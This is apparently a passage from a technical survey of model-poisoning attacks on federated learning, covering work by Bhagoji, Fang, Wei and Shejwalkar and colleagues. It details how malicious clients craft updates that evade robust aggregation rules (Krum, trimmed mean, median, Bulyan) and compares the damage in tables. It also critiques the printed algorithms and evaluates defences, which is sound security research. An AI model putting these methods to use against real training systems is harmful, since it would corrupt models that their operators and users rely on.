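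The attack loss $L_{\mathrm{atk}}$ is low when the adapted model makes the mistakes the attacker wants. The lower-level problem is adaptation instead of training, and it needs no labels. Attackers simplify the bilevel problem to a single level by replacing $w^*$ with the model's current parameters or a surrogate's.

A federated attacker cannot see the honest data or the other clients' updates. Iftee and colleagues therefore have the attacker test its poison on its own clean data and predict the next global model. To make this prediction, the attacker averages the last $k$ changes in the global model, $(w_t-w_{t-k})/k$, subtracts an estimate of its own contribution, and adds the update that its new poison would cause. When the server broadcasts the real model, the attacker compares it with the prediction and corrects its predictor.

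The main attack objective pushes predictions away from the true class and distributes them evenly over the other classes. An additional term keeps the average and spread of the network's activations close to their values for clean images, which should make the poison harder to notice and more likely to affect other clients.

The tests used CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which apply 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to two photograph collections. Five of the ten clients were malicious, although the threat model describes only one. Each malicious client poisoned half of its batch. The table shows accuracy in per cent, for all clients in the clean column and for only the honest clients in the other columns.

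| Dataset and method | No adaptation | Clean, federated averaging | Attack, no sharing | Attack, federated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Tent | 56.7 | 81.2 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA | 56.7 | 81.6 | 78.5 | 74.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C, Tent | 53.2 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C, CoTTA | 53.2 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 50.7 |

Without sharing, a malicious client cannot affect an honest one. Yet with CoTTA the honest clients were still 3 to 5 points below the clean figure, so part of the apparent damage must have another cause. Perhaps the honest clients had harder images than the average client. The last two columns better show the attack's effect through the server, which was a loss for honest clients of 3 to 4 points on CIFAR-10-C and 11 to 12 on CIFAR-100-C. On CIFAR-100-C, this removed almost all the benefit of adapting with Tent and made CoTTA worse than no adaptation.

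The attacks seem to have worked about as well with the surrogate as with the real parameters. With the real parameters, the main attack reduced honest accuracy to 77.4% and 54.6% on the two datasets, compared with 78.0% and 55.2% with the surrogate. Iftee and colleagues say that attacks were consistently more damaging with full access, but several of the other attack objectives did slightly more damage with the surrogate. Adding the term on internal signals strengthened the main attack on CIFAR-100-C but weakened it slightly on CIFAR-10-C.

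None of this shows how close the attack comes to solving the bilevel problem, because even the version with full access replaces $w^*$ by an approximation. The exact calculation might be feasible here, because Tent changes few parameters and adapts as the data arrive. An attacker could therefore differentiate through its steps, as in back-gradient optimisation, at least in a simulation with access to all data. Comparing the result with the surrogate attack would measure how much the approximation weakens the attack.

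## Fang and colleagues' attack on robust aggregation rules

An attacker who can send any update only has to predict how the server will combine the current round's updates. This lower-level problem is much smaller than simulating training. Fang and colleagues based their own attack, presented at USENIX Security in 2020, on this idea and tested back-gradient poisoning only for comparison. An attack from two years earlier used a cruder prediction that left out the other clients.

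### Ignoring the other clients

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, gave the attacker a single client and a narrow goal: the global model should take one particular picture of a sandal for a sneaker. Whether it does depends on the next global model, which the attacker cannot compute because it does not see the other updates. Bhagoji and colleagues replaced the next model with the estimate

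$$\hat w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_m \Delta_m,$$

where $\Delta_m$ is the malicious update and $\alpha_m$ its weight in the average. This treats the other clients as if they sent nothing. The attacker trains a local model that makes the desired mistake and multiplies the resulting update by $1/\alpha_m$, which is 10 for ten equally large clients.

The attack worked even though the estimate is wrong. After three rounds with ten clients training on Fashion-MNIST, the global model was highly confident in the wrong label but still classified other pictures well. Honest clients' data probably constrain the prediction for a single picture only weakly. A better estimate assumes that the other clients' combined update is the same as last time. It raised the model's second-round confidence in the wrong label from 0.63 to 0.82. For a stealthier variant, which also keeps the update close to honest ones,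 it raised the confidence from 0.17 to 0.47.

Bhagoji and colleagues also tested their attack against robust aggregation rules. Against Krum they used the stealthier variant with a multiplier of 2, and Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. Against the median they used no multiplier, and the model was about 90% confident in the wrong label in 11 of 14 rounds. But neither rule appears in the attacker's optimisation problem, so the attacker cannot calculate how much it can alter its update before the server discards it.

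### The aggregation rule as the lower level

Fang and colleagues put the rule into the constraint. Suppose that clients $1,\dots,f$ are malicious, and let $w_i$ be the local model that client $i$ would send without an attack. The malicious clients send $w'_1,\dots,w'_f$ instead. For each parameter $j$, let $s_j$ be 1 if the parameter would rise in this round without an attack and −1 if it would fall. The attacker solves

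$$\max_{w'_1,\dots,w'_f}\; s^\top (w - w')$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad w = A(w_1,\dots,w_n),\qquad w' = A(w'_1,\dots,w'_f,\,w_{f+1},\dots,w_n).$$

The attacker can only change $w'$, because $w$ is the global model without an attack. The objective, which Fang and colleagues call the directed deviation, adds up how far the attack pushes each parameter against the direction of training.

Fang and colleagues describe their attack only as an optimisation problem, but it is a bilevel problem whenever the aggregation rule is itself a minimisation, as the mean, the median and Krum are. The trimmed mean is a less clear case, because it minimises the squared distance to the values it keeps but chooses those values by sorting.

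This lower level is far easier to handle than training because the attacker can run the aggregation rule on a candidate and see the result. However, the upper level no longer measures damage, since it contains no loss or error rate, and it covers only one round. Fang and colleagues expect the deviations to accumulate over many rounds, but Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) later argued in *PoisonedFL* that the effects of such attacks partly cancel out between rounds.

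### Why the direction matters

Fang and colleagues first tried a simpler objective, the plain deviation $\lVert w-w'\rVert_1$, which rewards movement in any direction. They compared it with directed deviation using logistic regression on MNIST and an attacker with full knowledge. Under the trimmed mean, the error was 12% without an attack, 10% with plain deviation and 52% with directed deviation. Under the median, the figures were 13%, 12% and 29%.

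Plain deviation was therefore useless against these two rules. Fang and colleagues do not explain why, but it is probably because an attacker who maximises plain deviation pushes each parameter to whichever side allows the larger shift. That side depends largely on chance, so the attacker helps training about as often as it hinders it, and the pushes average out over hundreds of rounds.

Under Krum, plain deviation was slightly more effective than directed deviation, raising the error to 87% compared with 80%. Plain deviation sends a model in which every parameter is lower than in the current global model by the same amount. In the standard form of logistic regression for ten classes, this lowers all ten class scores equally and leaves every prediction unchanged. In that case, the attack can only have worked by stopping the model from learning, because the server discards a round's honest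 training whenever Krum selects the malicious model. The 87% error is consistent with this, since an untrained model would have about the same error.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, independently concluded that the key factor is the aggregate's direction. Proofs of robustness usually bound the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient. But gradient descent makes progress only if the two point in broadly the same direction, meaning their inner product is not negative. Near a minimum the true gradient is small, so an aggregate can be close to it and still point the wrong way. In their smallest example, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so training moves in the wrong direction.

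Xie and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10 with 25 clients, of which 12 were malicious when testing the median and 11 when testing Krum. The malicious clients sent a multiple of the true gradient with its sign reversed. A large multiple defeated the median, and a small one defeated Krum, which favours vectors close to others.

### The ten numbers under the median

The example with nine honest values from 0.6 to 1.4 shows how a robust rule changes the attacker's problem. If the malicious client sends −5, the mean falls from 1 to 0.4. The median of the ten values is halfway between the fifth and the sixth, which are now 0.9 and 1.0, so it falls only to 0.95. As a function of the malicious value $a$, the median is

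$$w(a) = \begin{cases} 0.95 & \text{if } a \le 0.9,\\ (1+a)/2 & \text{if } 0.9 \le a \le 1.1,\\ 1.05 & \text{if } a \ge 1.1. \end{cases}$$

The derivative of the median with respect to $a$ is 0.5 when $a$ is between 0.9 and 1.1, five times the derivative of the mean, and zero everywhere else. Suppose that the current global parameter is 0 and honest training would raise it to 1. Then $s=1$, and the attacker wants the median to be low. If the attacker starts at $a=2$, the median is 1.05, which is above the honest value of 1. But the derivative there is zero, so gradient ascent never changes $a$, even though any value up to 0.9 would be optimal.

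The hypergradient formula fails too. The median minimises a sum of absolute distances, which is piecewise linear, so the second derivative is zero wherever it exists and the formula would divide by zero. The minimiser is also not unique when $a=-5$, because every number from 0.9 to 1.0 minimises the sum, and the server takes the midpoint only by convention. An optimistic attacker would assume the server picks 0.9, while a pessimistic one would assume it picks 1.0, which means no damage.

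An attacker does not need derivatives here. Lowering a value never raises the median, so the lowest permitted value is always among the best choices. The same holds for the trimmed mean. If the server removes the highest and lowest values, sending −5 makes it discard −5 and 1.4, and the rest again average 0.95.

A downward shift of 0.05 only slows a parameter that is moving from 0 to 1. But if the honest values averaged 0.03 with the same spread, the same shift would turn a small rise into a fall of 0.02. The attack is therefore most effective late in training, when the differences between honest clients' values are larger than their average change.

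### The exact attack on the trimmed mean and median

Fang and colleagues give the attacker a simple method for these two rules. If a parameter would rise without the attack, all malicious clients send values below the smallest honest one, and if it would fall, they send values above the largest. With full knowledge, this exactly maximises the directed deviation, so it is globally optimal, but only for this objective in a single round. To avoid standing out, the malicious clients draw their values at random between the honest extreme and a point a factor of two beyond it.

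How far the malicious values lie beyond the honest ones makes no difference to the result. A server that trims $f$ values at each end discards all the malicious values at one end and $f$ honest values at the other, and the damage comes entirely from losing those honest values. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and send values below all the honest ones, the server averages the lowest 60 of the 80 honest values. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, this shifts the trimmed mean by about 0.42 standard deviations, while the median shifts by about 0.3.

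The attacker does not need extreme values to shift the median. With 80 honest clients, any value below the 30th smallest honest value lowers the median as much as an extreme one would. Malicious clients could therefore send values that look ordinary in every parameter, which would make them harder to detect than in Fang and colleagues' version.

**Partial knowledge.** Without the honest models, the attacker knows neither the directions $s$ nor the extremes of the honest values, but it has the clean models that its own $f$ clients would have sent. It estimates each $s_j$ by comparing the average of these models with the current global model, and uses their mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ to estimate the range of the honest values. It then sends values between 3 and 4 standard deviations from $\mu_j$, opposite the estimated direction. If 80 honest values follow the same normal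 distribution, a value at 3 standard deviations lies beyond all of them with probability 90%, and one at 4 with probability 99.7%.

In a test with a neural network and the trimmed mean, the attacker estimated the direction correctly for 72% of the parameters with 50 clients and 76% with 100. Random guesses would be right half the time. At 76%, the attacker pushes almost a quarter of the parameters in the direction training would move them, though these may mostly be parameters that hardly move.

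### Krum: one direction and a halving search

The attack on Krum is harder to optimise, because Krum outputs a single local model and either selects a malicious one or does not. Fang and colleagues made two simplifications, which they say may give a suboptimal attack. First, they fix the direction of the malicious model and leave only its distance free:

$$w'_1 = w_t - \lambda s,\qquad \lambda>0.$$

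Second, the other $f-1$ malicious clients send copies of $w'_1$. These copies are at distance zero from $w'_1$ and add nothing to its Krum score, so $w'_1$ only needs to be fairly close to $n-2f-1$ honest models. The clients add slight noise to the copies at the end, since identical models would be easy to spot. With $d$ parameters, $s^\top s = d$ and the objective becomes $s^\top(w-w_t)+\lambda d$. The first term is constant, so the attacker looks for the largest $\lambda$ at which Krum still selects $w'_1$.

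An upper bound on $\lambda$ gives the search its starting point. Let $E$ be the lowest score that any honest model has when only honest neighbours count, and let $R$ be the distance from $w_t$ to the farthest honest model. If Krum selects $w'_1$, its score is at most $E$. By the triangle inequality, $w'_1$ is at least $\lambda\sqrt d - R$ away from every honest model, and $n-2f-1$ of these models count towards its score. Hence

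$$\lambda \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\left(\sqrt{\frac{E}{n-2f-1}} + R\right).$$

The attacker first sets $\lambda$ to this bound and runs Krum. If Krum does not select $w'_1$, the attacker halves $\lambda$ and tries again. The attacker gives up when $\lambda$ falls below 0.00001.

Fang and colleagues call this a binary search, but it never increases $\lambda$ after a success, so the result can be little more than half of the largest possible $\lambda$. In an idealised case with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, suppose that each honest model lies at distance $r$ from the honest average, in a direction at right angles to the others, and that the average moves very little. An honest model then has a score of $78\times 2r^2$. A group of malicious models at distance $D$ from the average has a score of $59\,(r^2+D^2)$, so Krum selects one of them as long as $D$ is below $1.28r$. The search starts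 at $2.63r$, fails there and at $1.31r$, and stops at $0.66r$. A few more steps between the last two values would have nearly doubled the distance. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, call the solution far from optimal.

The same calculation shows why Krum is so vulnerable. Krum can select a malicious model that is farther from the honest average than the honest models are, and that model then becomes the whole global model. By comparison, the attack on the trimmed mean moves the result by only $0.42r$.

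With partial knowledge, the attacker estimates $s$ as before and uses the clean models of its own clients in place of the honest clients' models. It looks for a $\lambda$ at which Krum would select the malicious model from this small group. If it finds none, it adds a copy of the malicious model to the group and searches again.

*Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* (2023) describes an attack that, instead of fixing the direction, fine-tunes a predicted honest model until it is inaccurate while changing it as little as possible. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) keeps the fixed direction and also applies the attack to Multi-Krum.

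### Tests on four datasets

Fang and colleagues used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and two medical datasets, CH-MNIST and Breast Cancer Wisconsin. CH-MNIST has 5,000 images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer, in eight classes. Breast Cancer Wisconsin describes the cell nuclei of 569 tumour samples by 30 features. There were 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and every client took one gradient step in every round. Training lasted 500 rounds with logistic regression and 2,000 with neural networks.

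To make the data non-IID, Fang and colleagues divided the clients into as many groups as there are classes and sent each example to the group for its class with probability 0.5. With ten classes, about half of a client's images belong to one class. With two classes, a probability of 0.5 is the same as a random split, so the breast cancer data were IID. That dataset has 455 training examples, so each client had only four or five.

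The table shows error rates in per cent without an attack, with partial knowledge and with full knowledge, in that order.

| Dataset and model | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 14 / 72 / 80 | 12 / 23 / 52 | 13 / 19 / 29 |
| MNIST, network | 11 / 75 / 77 | 6 / 14 / 23 | 6 / 28 / 32 |
| Fashion-MNIST, network | 16 / 90 / 91 | 10 / 26 / 28 | 9 / 21 / 29 |
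| CH-MNIST, network | 29 / 73 / 81 | 17 / 69 / 69 | 17 / 57 / 63 |
| Breast cancer, network | 3 / 17 / 17 | 2 / 14 / 15 | 3 / 17 / 18 |

Krum did worst on all the image datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, its model was no better than random guessing. The trimmed mean and the median were more robust, and neither was consistently better than the other. Partial knowledge was often almost as useful to the attacker as full knowledge, which matters because Fang and colleagues say that full knowledge has limited applicability in practice. The main exception is logistic regression under the trimmed mean, where knowing the honest models raised the attack's impact from 11 to 40 points.

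Two simpler attacks did much less harm. Flipping the labels on malicious clients raised the error in some cases, for example from 17% to 37% on CH-MNIST under the trimmed mean, but had little effect in most. Random models had even less effect, but they were a weak baseline because Fang and colleagues drew each parameter from a distribution fitted to the clean models.

These results are consistent with the theory. Fang and colleagues point out that guarantees like Yin and colleagues' give only the order of the error, omitting constants that can be large in practice. Those guarantees also assume IID data and a strongly convex loss, and none of the five main tests satisfies both conditions.

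In the smaller trial with 6,000 MNIST images, Fang and colleagues also used their trimmed-mean attack against the plain mean. The error rose from 10% to 54% with partial knowledge and to 69% with full knowledge. Under the attacks on the robust rules, the corresponding errors were 27% and 32% for the trimmed mean, 19% and 21% for the median, and 85% and 89% for Krum. The trimmed mean and median therefore gave some protection, while Krum did worse than the plain mean. However, the comparison understates how vulnerable the plain mean is, because an attacker could have sent it far larger values.

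The attacks became effective once more than 10–15% of the clients were malicious. They generally did more damage when the data were less evenly distributed, because honest models that differ more leave more room for malicious ones to deviate. When clients took more gradient steps per round, the error under attack fell, but so did the error without an attack.

A server that kept the most accurate global model from all rounds, instead of the last one, did somewhat better. Fang and colleagues call this only slightly more secure, but for the network trained on MNIST with median aggregation, it reduced the error from 28% to 11% when the attacker had partial knowledge. Much of the damage in that case must have been temporary. The server would need good test data to pick the right round.

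If an attacker guesses the aggregation rule wrongly, how much less damage the attack does depends on the rules involved. With logistic regression on MNIST and partial knowledge, the attack designed for Krum raised the error under the median from 13% to 18%, nearly as much as the attack designed for the median. Under the trimmed mean, it raised the error only from 12% to 15%. The attack designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum. Bulyan first selects models by running Krum repeatedly, then averages the values closest to the median in each parameter. The Krum attack raised the error under Bulyan from 14% to 36%.

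### Rejecting updates by error or by loss

Fang and colleagues tested two defences that use a small validation set on the server. For each client, the server computes one global model with that client's local model and one without it. In error-rate-based rejection, the server compares the two models' error rates on the validation set and discards the $f$ clients that raise the error most. Loss-function-based rejection does the same with the loss. The server then applies its usual aggregation rule to the remaining local models. A third version discards every client that either test rejects.

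Fang and colleagues tested these on logistic regression, with 100 validation images and an attacker who had partial knowledge. The table shows the error rates under the attack designed for each rule. The same attack is used for the trimmed mean and the median.

| Defence | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 14% | 12% | 13% |
| Attack, no defence | 72% | 23% | 19% |
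| Rejection by error rate | 62% | 21% | 25% |
| Rejection by loss | 58% | 12% | 13% |
| Both | 48% | 12% | 14% |

Rejection by loss completely removed the effect of the attack under the trimmed mean and the median. Rejection by error rate hardly helped, and under the median it made matters worse. With 100 validation images, the error rate can change only in steps of one percentage point, and leaving out one client in 100 usually affects the model too little to change it, while the loss also reflects small changes.

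Neither defence protected Krum, probably because the malicious clients send near-copies of one model. If the server leaves out one of them, Krum selects another and the global model barely changes, so each malicious client appears harmless when the server tests it alone. Leaving out groups of similar models might work better.

Rejection by loss changes the lower level, but the attacker in these tests still solved the problem for the undefended rule. An attacker who knew about the defence could include it in the constraint and look for models that raise the validation loss, but not enough to be among the $f$ worst. Fang and colleagues did not test this. They do note that the defences slow down learning from new data, because honest clients with unusual data may look malicious.

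### Steering towards a chosen model

Wei, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning*, kept the aggregation rule in the constraint but changed the upper level. Their attacker picks a model $w^*$ with the behaviour it wants and minimises the distance between $w^*$ and the aggregate:

$$\min_{w'_1,\dots,w'_f}\; \lVert w' - w^*\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w' = A(w'_1,\dots,w'_f,\,w_{f+1},\dots,w_n).$$

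Fang and colleagues call the problem under Krum bilevel, with the aggregation rule as the inner problem. Directed deviation specifies only which way the attacker should push the model, whereas this objective also specifies where to stop, so it suits targeted attacks.

Under the mean, the attacker can solve for the malicious model directly. If the malicious clients have a combined weight of $P$, and $m$ is the average of their clean models, the attacker assumes that honest clients also average $m$ and sends

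$$\frac{w^* - (1-P)\,m}{P}.$$

Wei and colleagues' printed formula for partial knowledge adds a multiple of $m$ where it should subtract a multiple, so it would not reach $w^*$ even if the assumption were exactly right.

Under Krum, the attacker starts from the current global model and moves a malicious model towards the target $w^*$ by gradient descent on the squared distance between them. The other malicious clients send noisy copies. After each step the attacker runs Krum, and if Krum does not select the malicious model, the attacker undoes the step and tries a shorter one. Gradient descent on the squared distance moves straight towards $w^*$, so this is again a search along a single line. But because it continues from the last accepted point, it gets closer to the limit of what Krum accepts than a search that stops at its first success.

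Wei and colleagues compared the two approaches in an untargeted test, in which their attack maximised the honest training loss instead of using the distance. They trained a linear classifier under Krum to distinguish even from odd MNIST digits, with 50 clients, ten of them malicious, and the least uneven of the data splits. With full knowledge, their attack raised the error to 42.5% and Fang and colleagues' attack raised it to 28.7%. With partial knowledge, the errors were 22.2% and 16.9%, compared with 15.5% for adding random noise. Krum selected a malicious model in every round of both full-knowledge attacks, so the difference must come from how harmful the models were. Wei and colleagues' attack took 3.4 seconds, and Fang and colleagues' took 0.08 seconds.

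In the targeted tests, the attacker tried to make a network classify every MNIST digit as the one before it, and 0 as 9. After 50 rounds under Krum, the network assigned the attacker's label to 90.4% of test digits when the attacker had full knowledge and 54.6% when the attacker had partial knowledge. In the full-knowledge test, Krum selected a malicious model in only a third of the rounds, but each selection replaces the whole global model. Bhagoji and colleagues' attack reached about 5%, though they had designed it for a single client and a handful of chosen images.

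Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who does not know the aggregation rule. The attacker compares each new global model with the one it sent, then attacks more aggressively if the two are close and less aggressively if they are not. Under Krum, this attack succeeded on 75.7% of digits when 20% of the clients were malicious, but on only 11.6% when 12% were.

The attack is "covert" only in that its models get past the aggregation rule. A network that misreads nearly every digit would fail even a simple accuracy check. A target model that made fewer mistakes would be harder to notice. It would probably also be easier to reach, because it would lie closer to the honest models, but Wei and colleagues did not test one.

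## Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's search for the most damaging update

Fang and colleagues designed a separate attack for each kind of aggregation rule. In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr instead formulated one optimisation problem that covers every rule, and adapted it to attackers who do not know which rule the server uses. Two of the resulting attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, became standard tests for new defences. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) still list them among current attacks.

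### One direction and one unknown number

Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average of the honest updates that the attacker knows. All $f$ malicious clients send the same vector, $\Delta' = \bar\Delta + \gamma p$, where $p$ is a direction and $\gamma$ sets how far to go in it. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\gamma,\,p}\; \bigl\lVert \bar\Delta - A(\Delta',\dots,\Delta',\,\Delta_{f+1},\dots,\Delta_n)\bigr\rVert .$$

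This is the distance between the server's aggregate under attack and the honest average. The aggregation rule $A$ is again the lower level, and the upper level again covers a single round and contains no error rate.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr call this problem computationally intractable. The direction has as many components as the model has parameters, and most robust rules are not differentiable, so gradient ascent is not straightforward. They therefore fix the direction $p$ and search only for $\gamma$, which gives at best the most damaging update for that $p$. They leave the search for the best direction to future work.

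The attacker starts with a large $\gamma$ and checks whether the malicious update meets the attack's condition, for example whether Krum selects it. If it does, the attacker increases $\gamma$, and otherwise decreases it. The step halves each time, and the search stops when $\gamma$ hardly changes. In the algorithm as printed, $\gamma$ can never fall below half its starting value, because the first move is a quarter of that value and each later move is half the one before. Doubling the initial step would fix this error.

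The fixed vector $p$ also provides a direction, which Fang and colleagues' plain distance objective lacked, so the choice of $p$ matters a great deal.

### Choosing the direction

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried three directions:

- **Inverse unit vector**, $p = -\bar\Delta/\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert$, which points directly against the honest average.
- **Inverse sign**, $p = -\operatorname{sign}(\bar\Delta)$, which pushes every parameter against the honest average by the same amount. Fang and colleagues used this direction against Krum.
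- **Inverse standard deviation**, $p = -\operatorname{std}(\Delta_i)$, which pushes each parameter in proportion to how much honest clients disagree about it.

No direction was the most damaging in every setting. Against Krum on MNIST, the inverse unit vector raised the model's accuracy by 4.7 points, while the inverse sign lowered it by 24.1. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR10, the inverse standard deviation lowered accuracy by 36.8 points, the inverse sign by 16.3 and the inverse unit vector by 14.2. On a dataset of shopping records, the inverse unit vector did the most damage under every aggregation rule.

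The inverse standard deviation is surprisingly successful, given that it ignores which way training is going. But it pushes every parameter the same way in every round, so its effects probably add up instead of cancelling out like those of the undirected pushes that Fang and colleagues tested.

An attacker has to choose a direction before seeing its effect, so Shejwalkar and Houmansadr suggest first simulating a small federation on the malicious clients' own data. An attacker with 20 of 100 clients would simulate 20 honest clients and four malicious ones, try all three directions and keep the most damaging. The directions ranked the same in these simulations as in the full experiments. If the attacker doesn't know the server's aggregation rule, it picks the direction that does best against most rules.

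### Four kinds of attacker

Earlier attacks mostly assumed one fixed level of knowledge. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr separate knowledge of the honest updates from knowledge of the aggregation rule, which gives four settings:

| | Sees the honest updates | Has only the malicious clients' data |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the rule** | agr-updates | agr-only |
| **Does not know the rule** | updates-only | agnostic |

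"AGR" is their abbreviation for the aggregation rule. An attacker who cannot see the honest updates estimates $\bar\Delta$ from the malicious clients' own clean updates, as in Fang and colleagues' partial-knowledge attack. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr concede that the agr-updates attacker has limited practical significance, but a server operator can use it to test a rule against the worst case.

### When the attacker knows the rule

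Against Krum, the attacker looks for the largest $\gamma$ at which Krum still selects a malicious update. Against Multi-Krum, it looks for the largest $\gamma$ at which all $f$ malicious updates are among those the server averages. It does the same against Bulyan, because Bulyan selects updates as Multi-Krum does before trimming them, and against adaptive federated averaging (AFA), which discards updates whose direction differs too much from a weighted average of all updates. Against the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker maximises the distance itself.

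Requiring the server to accept every malicious update also restricts the attack. A larger $\gamma$ that gets only some of them accepted might do more harm, and the experiments suggest that it sometimes does. On handwriting data, an attacker who could not see the honest updates lowered accuracy under Multi-Krum by 57.1 points with the tailored attack and by 79.5 points with Min-Max, which does not use the rule. An attacker who knows the rule could also run Min-Max, so the tailored attack was not the most damaging one available.

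Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also call Fang and colleagues' rejection defences "fundamentally broken". Suppose, they argue, the server tests each client by running Multi-Krum with and without its update, and the malicious updates are enormous. Multi-Krum removes them all in either case, so leaving one out barely changes the aggregate, and malicious and honest clients get almost the same score. Some malicious updates then pass the test and ruin the model. In the experiments, accuracy fell to random guessing on every dataset where they report this result in full.

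The last step of the argument works only if the server takes a plain average of the surviving updates. In the defence Fang and colleagues describe, the server applies its robust rule to those updates, and a trimmed mean would again discard the enormous ones. The criticism of the scoring is sound, but the total collapse seems to depend on a weaker version of the defence.

### When the attacker does not know the rule

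The earlier attack for this case is *A Little Is Enough* (2019) by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, usually shortened to LIE. It makes small changes to many parameters, and evaded the defences of its time. Each malicious value lies $z$ standard deviations from the honest average. *SoK* gives the formula for $z$, which is the largest number that satisfies

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-\lfloor n/2+1\rfloor}{n-f},$$

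where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The formula depends on how many clients make a majority. With 50 clients, ten of them malicious, a majority is 26, so the attacker needs 16 honest clients whose values are at least as high as the malicious one. If honest values are normally distributed, 16 of the 40 lie more than about 0.25 standard deviations above the average. When the malicious clients all submit a value at that point, which is well within the ordinary range, 26 clients are at or above it, so the median must be at least that high.

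Shejwalkar and Houmansadr thought this needlessly timid. Robust rules mostly discard updates that are far from the others, so an attacker can go as far out as honest clients do. **Min-Max** takes the largest $\gamma$ for which the malicious update is no farther from any honest update than two honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i \lVert \Delta' - \Delta_i\rVert \;\le\; \max_{i,j}\lVert \Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert .$$

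**Min-Sum** limits the sum of squared distances instead:

$$\sum_i \lVert \Delta'-\Delta_i\rVert^2 \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j \lVert \Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2 .$$

Both conditions hold at $\gamma=0$ and fail for good once $\gamma$ passes a certain point, so the search finds the true optimum for the chosen direction. Min-Sum does not even need a search. Expanding the squares around the honest average cancels the cross terms and leaves

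$$\gamma\,\lVert p\rVert = \max_i \lVert \Delta_i - \bar\Delta\rVert .$$

In Min-Sum, the malicious update is exactly as far from the average as the farthest honest update, whatever the direction. In the example with nine honest values from 0.6 to 1.4, Min-Sum and Min-Max attackers who push downwards both send 0.6. Under the median, sending 0.6 does as much damage as sending −5.

In the idealised case used earlier for Krum, where every honest update lies at distance $r$ from the average, LIE places the malicious update about $0.29r$ from the average, and Min-Max and Min-Sum place it at $r$. Fang and colleagues' halving search reached $0.66r$, and Krum's limit was $1.28r$. Knowing the aggregation rule therefore helps an attacker less than one might expect, since Min-Max and Min-Sum go further than the halving search without knowing it.

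Min-Max and Min-Sum search the same region in this idealised case, although Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say that Min-Max searches a much larger one. Min-Max does go farther if honest clients fall into opposing groups, as they may with non-IID data. The printed formula for Min-Sum compares the malicious update with the honest update that has the largest sum. Using the smallest sum instead would make the attack stricter and fit their description better, and perhaps their results too.

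### Results on four datasets

The tests used four datasets, with 20% of the clients malicious:

- **CIFAR10**, spread over 50 clients with 1,000 images each, with two networks, AlexNet and VGG11.
- **MNIST**, over 100 clients with 600 images each.
- **Purchase**, shopping records with 600 yes-or-no features in 100 classes, over 80 clients with 2,000 records each.
- **FEMNIST**, letters and digits in 62 classes from 3,400 writers, with 60 writers selected per round.

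Only the FEMNIST dataset is non-IID. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr chose IID data for the rest because it is the hardest to poison. They report the attack impact on the best global model from all rounds, which favours the defender, and average it over three runs.

The table shows the attack impact in percentage points on CIFAR10 with AlexNet when the attacker cannot see the honest updates. Only the tailored attacks and Fang's attack use knowledge of the aggregation rule.

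| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Fang | Tailored | LIE | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 19.8 | 43.1 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 11.2 | 35.3 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 11.8 | 34.6 | 30.0 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 12.9 | 45.0 | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| Median | 65.5% | 12.6 | 39.1 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 |
| AFA | 66.8% | 6.1 | 46.8 | 5.5 | 22.2 | 16.0 |

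The paper's introduction reports larger gains. It says that, against Bulyan and without any knowledge of honest updates, the new attacks reduce accuracy by 45.6 points when the attacker knows the aggregation rule and 44.5 when it does not, compared with 11.8 for Fang's attack and 30.0 for LIE. However, the figures for the new attacks come from an attacker who sees the honest updates. With equal knowledge, the new attacks reduce accuracy by 34.6 and 41.1 points, still more than either earlier attack.

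The attack designed without knowledge of the aggregation rule also beat the tailored one here, as it did against Multi-Krum on FEMNIST. Evidently, moving the aggregate as far as possible in one round does not always do the most damage over a whole training run.

Seeing the honest updates helped the attacker most against Krum. On CIFAR10 with VGG11, the accuracy loss fell from 49.1 points for the best-informed attacker to 25.9 for the agnostic one. Under Multi-Krum, it fell only from 32.5 to 32.3. Krum outputs a single update, so an attacker gains by positioning its own precisely, whereas the other rules include many honest updates in the aggregate whatever the attacker does.

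The damage varied widely between datasets. On Purchase, the tailored attack reduced Krum's accuracy from 62% to about 1%, the level of random guessing, using only 5% of the clients. LIE raised Krum's accuracy there by more than 15 points. On MNIST, the median lost only about 4 points even to the best-informed attacker. When the server used ten of the 50 CIFAR10 clients per round instead of all of them, the attacks did less harm because some rounds included few or no malicious clients. Under the trimmed mean with AlexNet, the largest loss fell from 45.8 points to 14.0.

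### The criticism of Fang and colleagues

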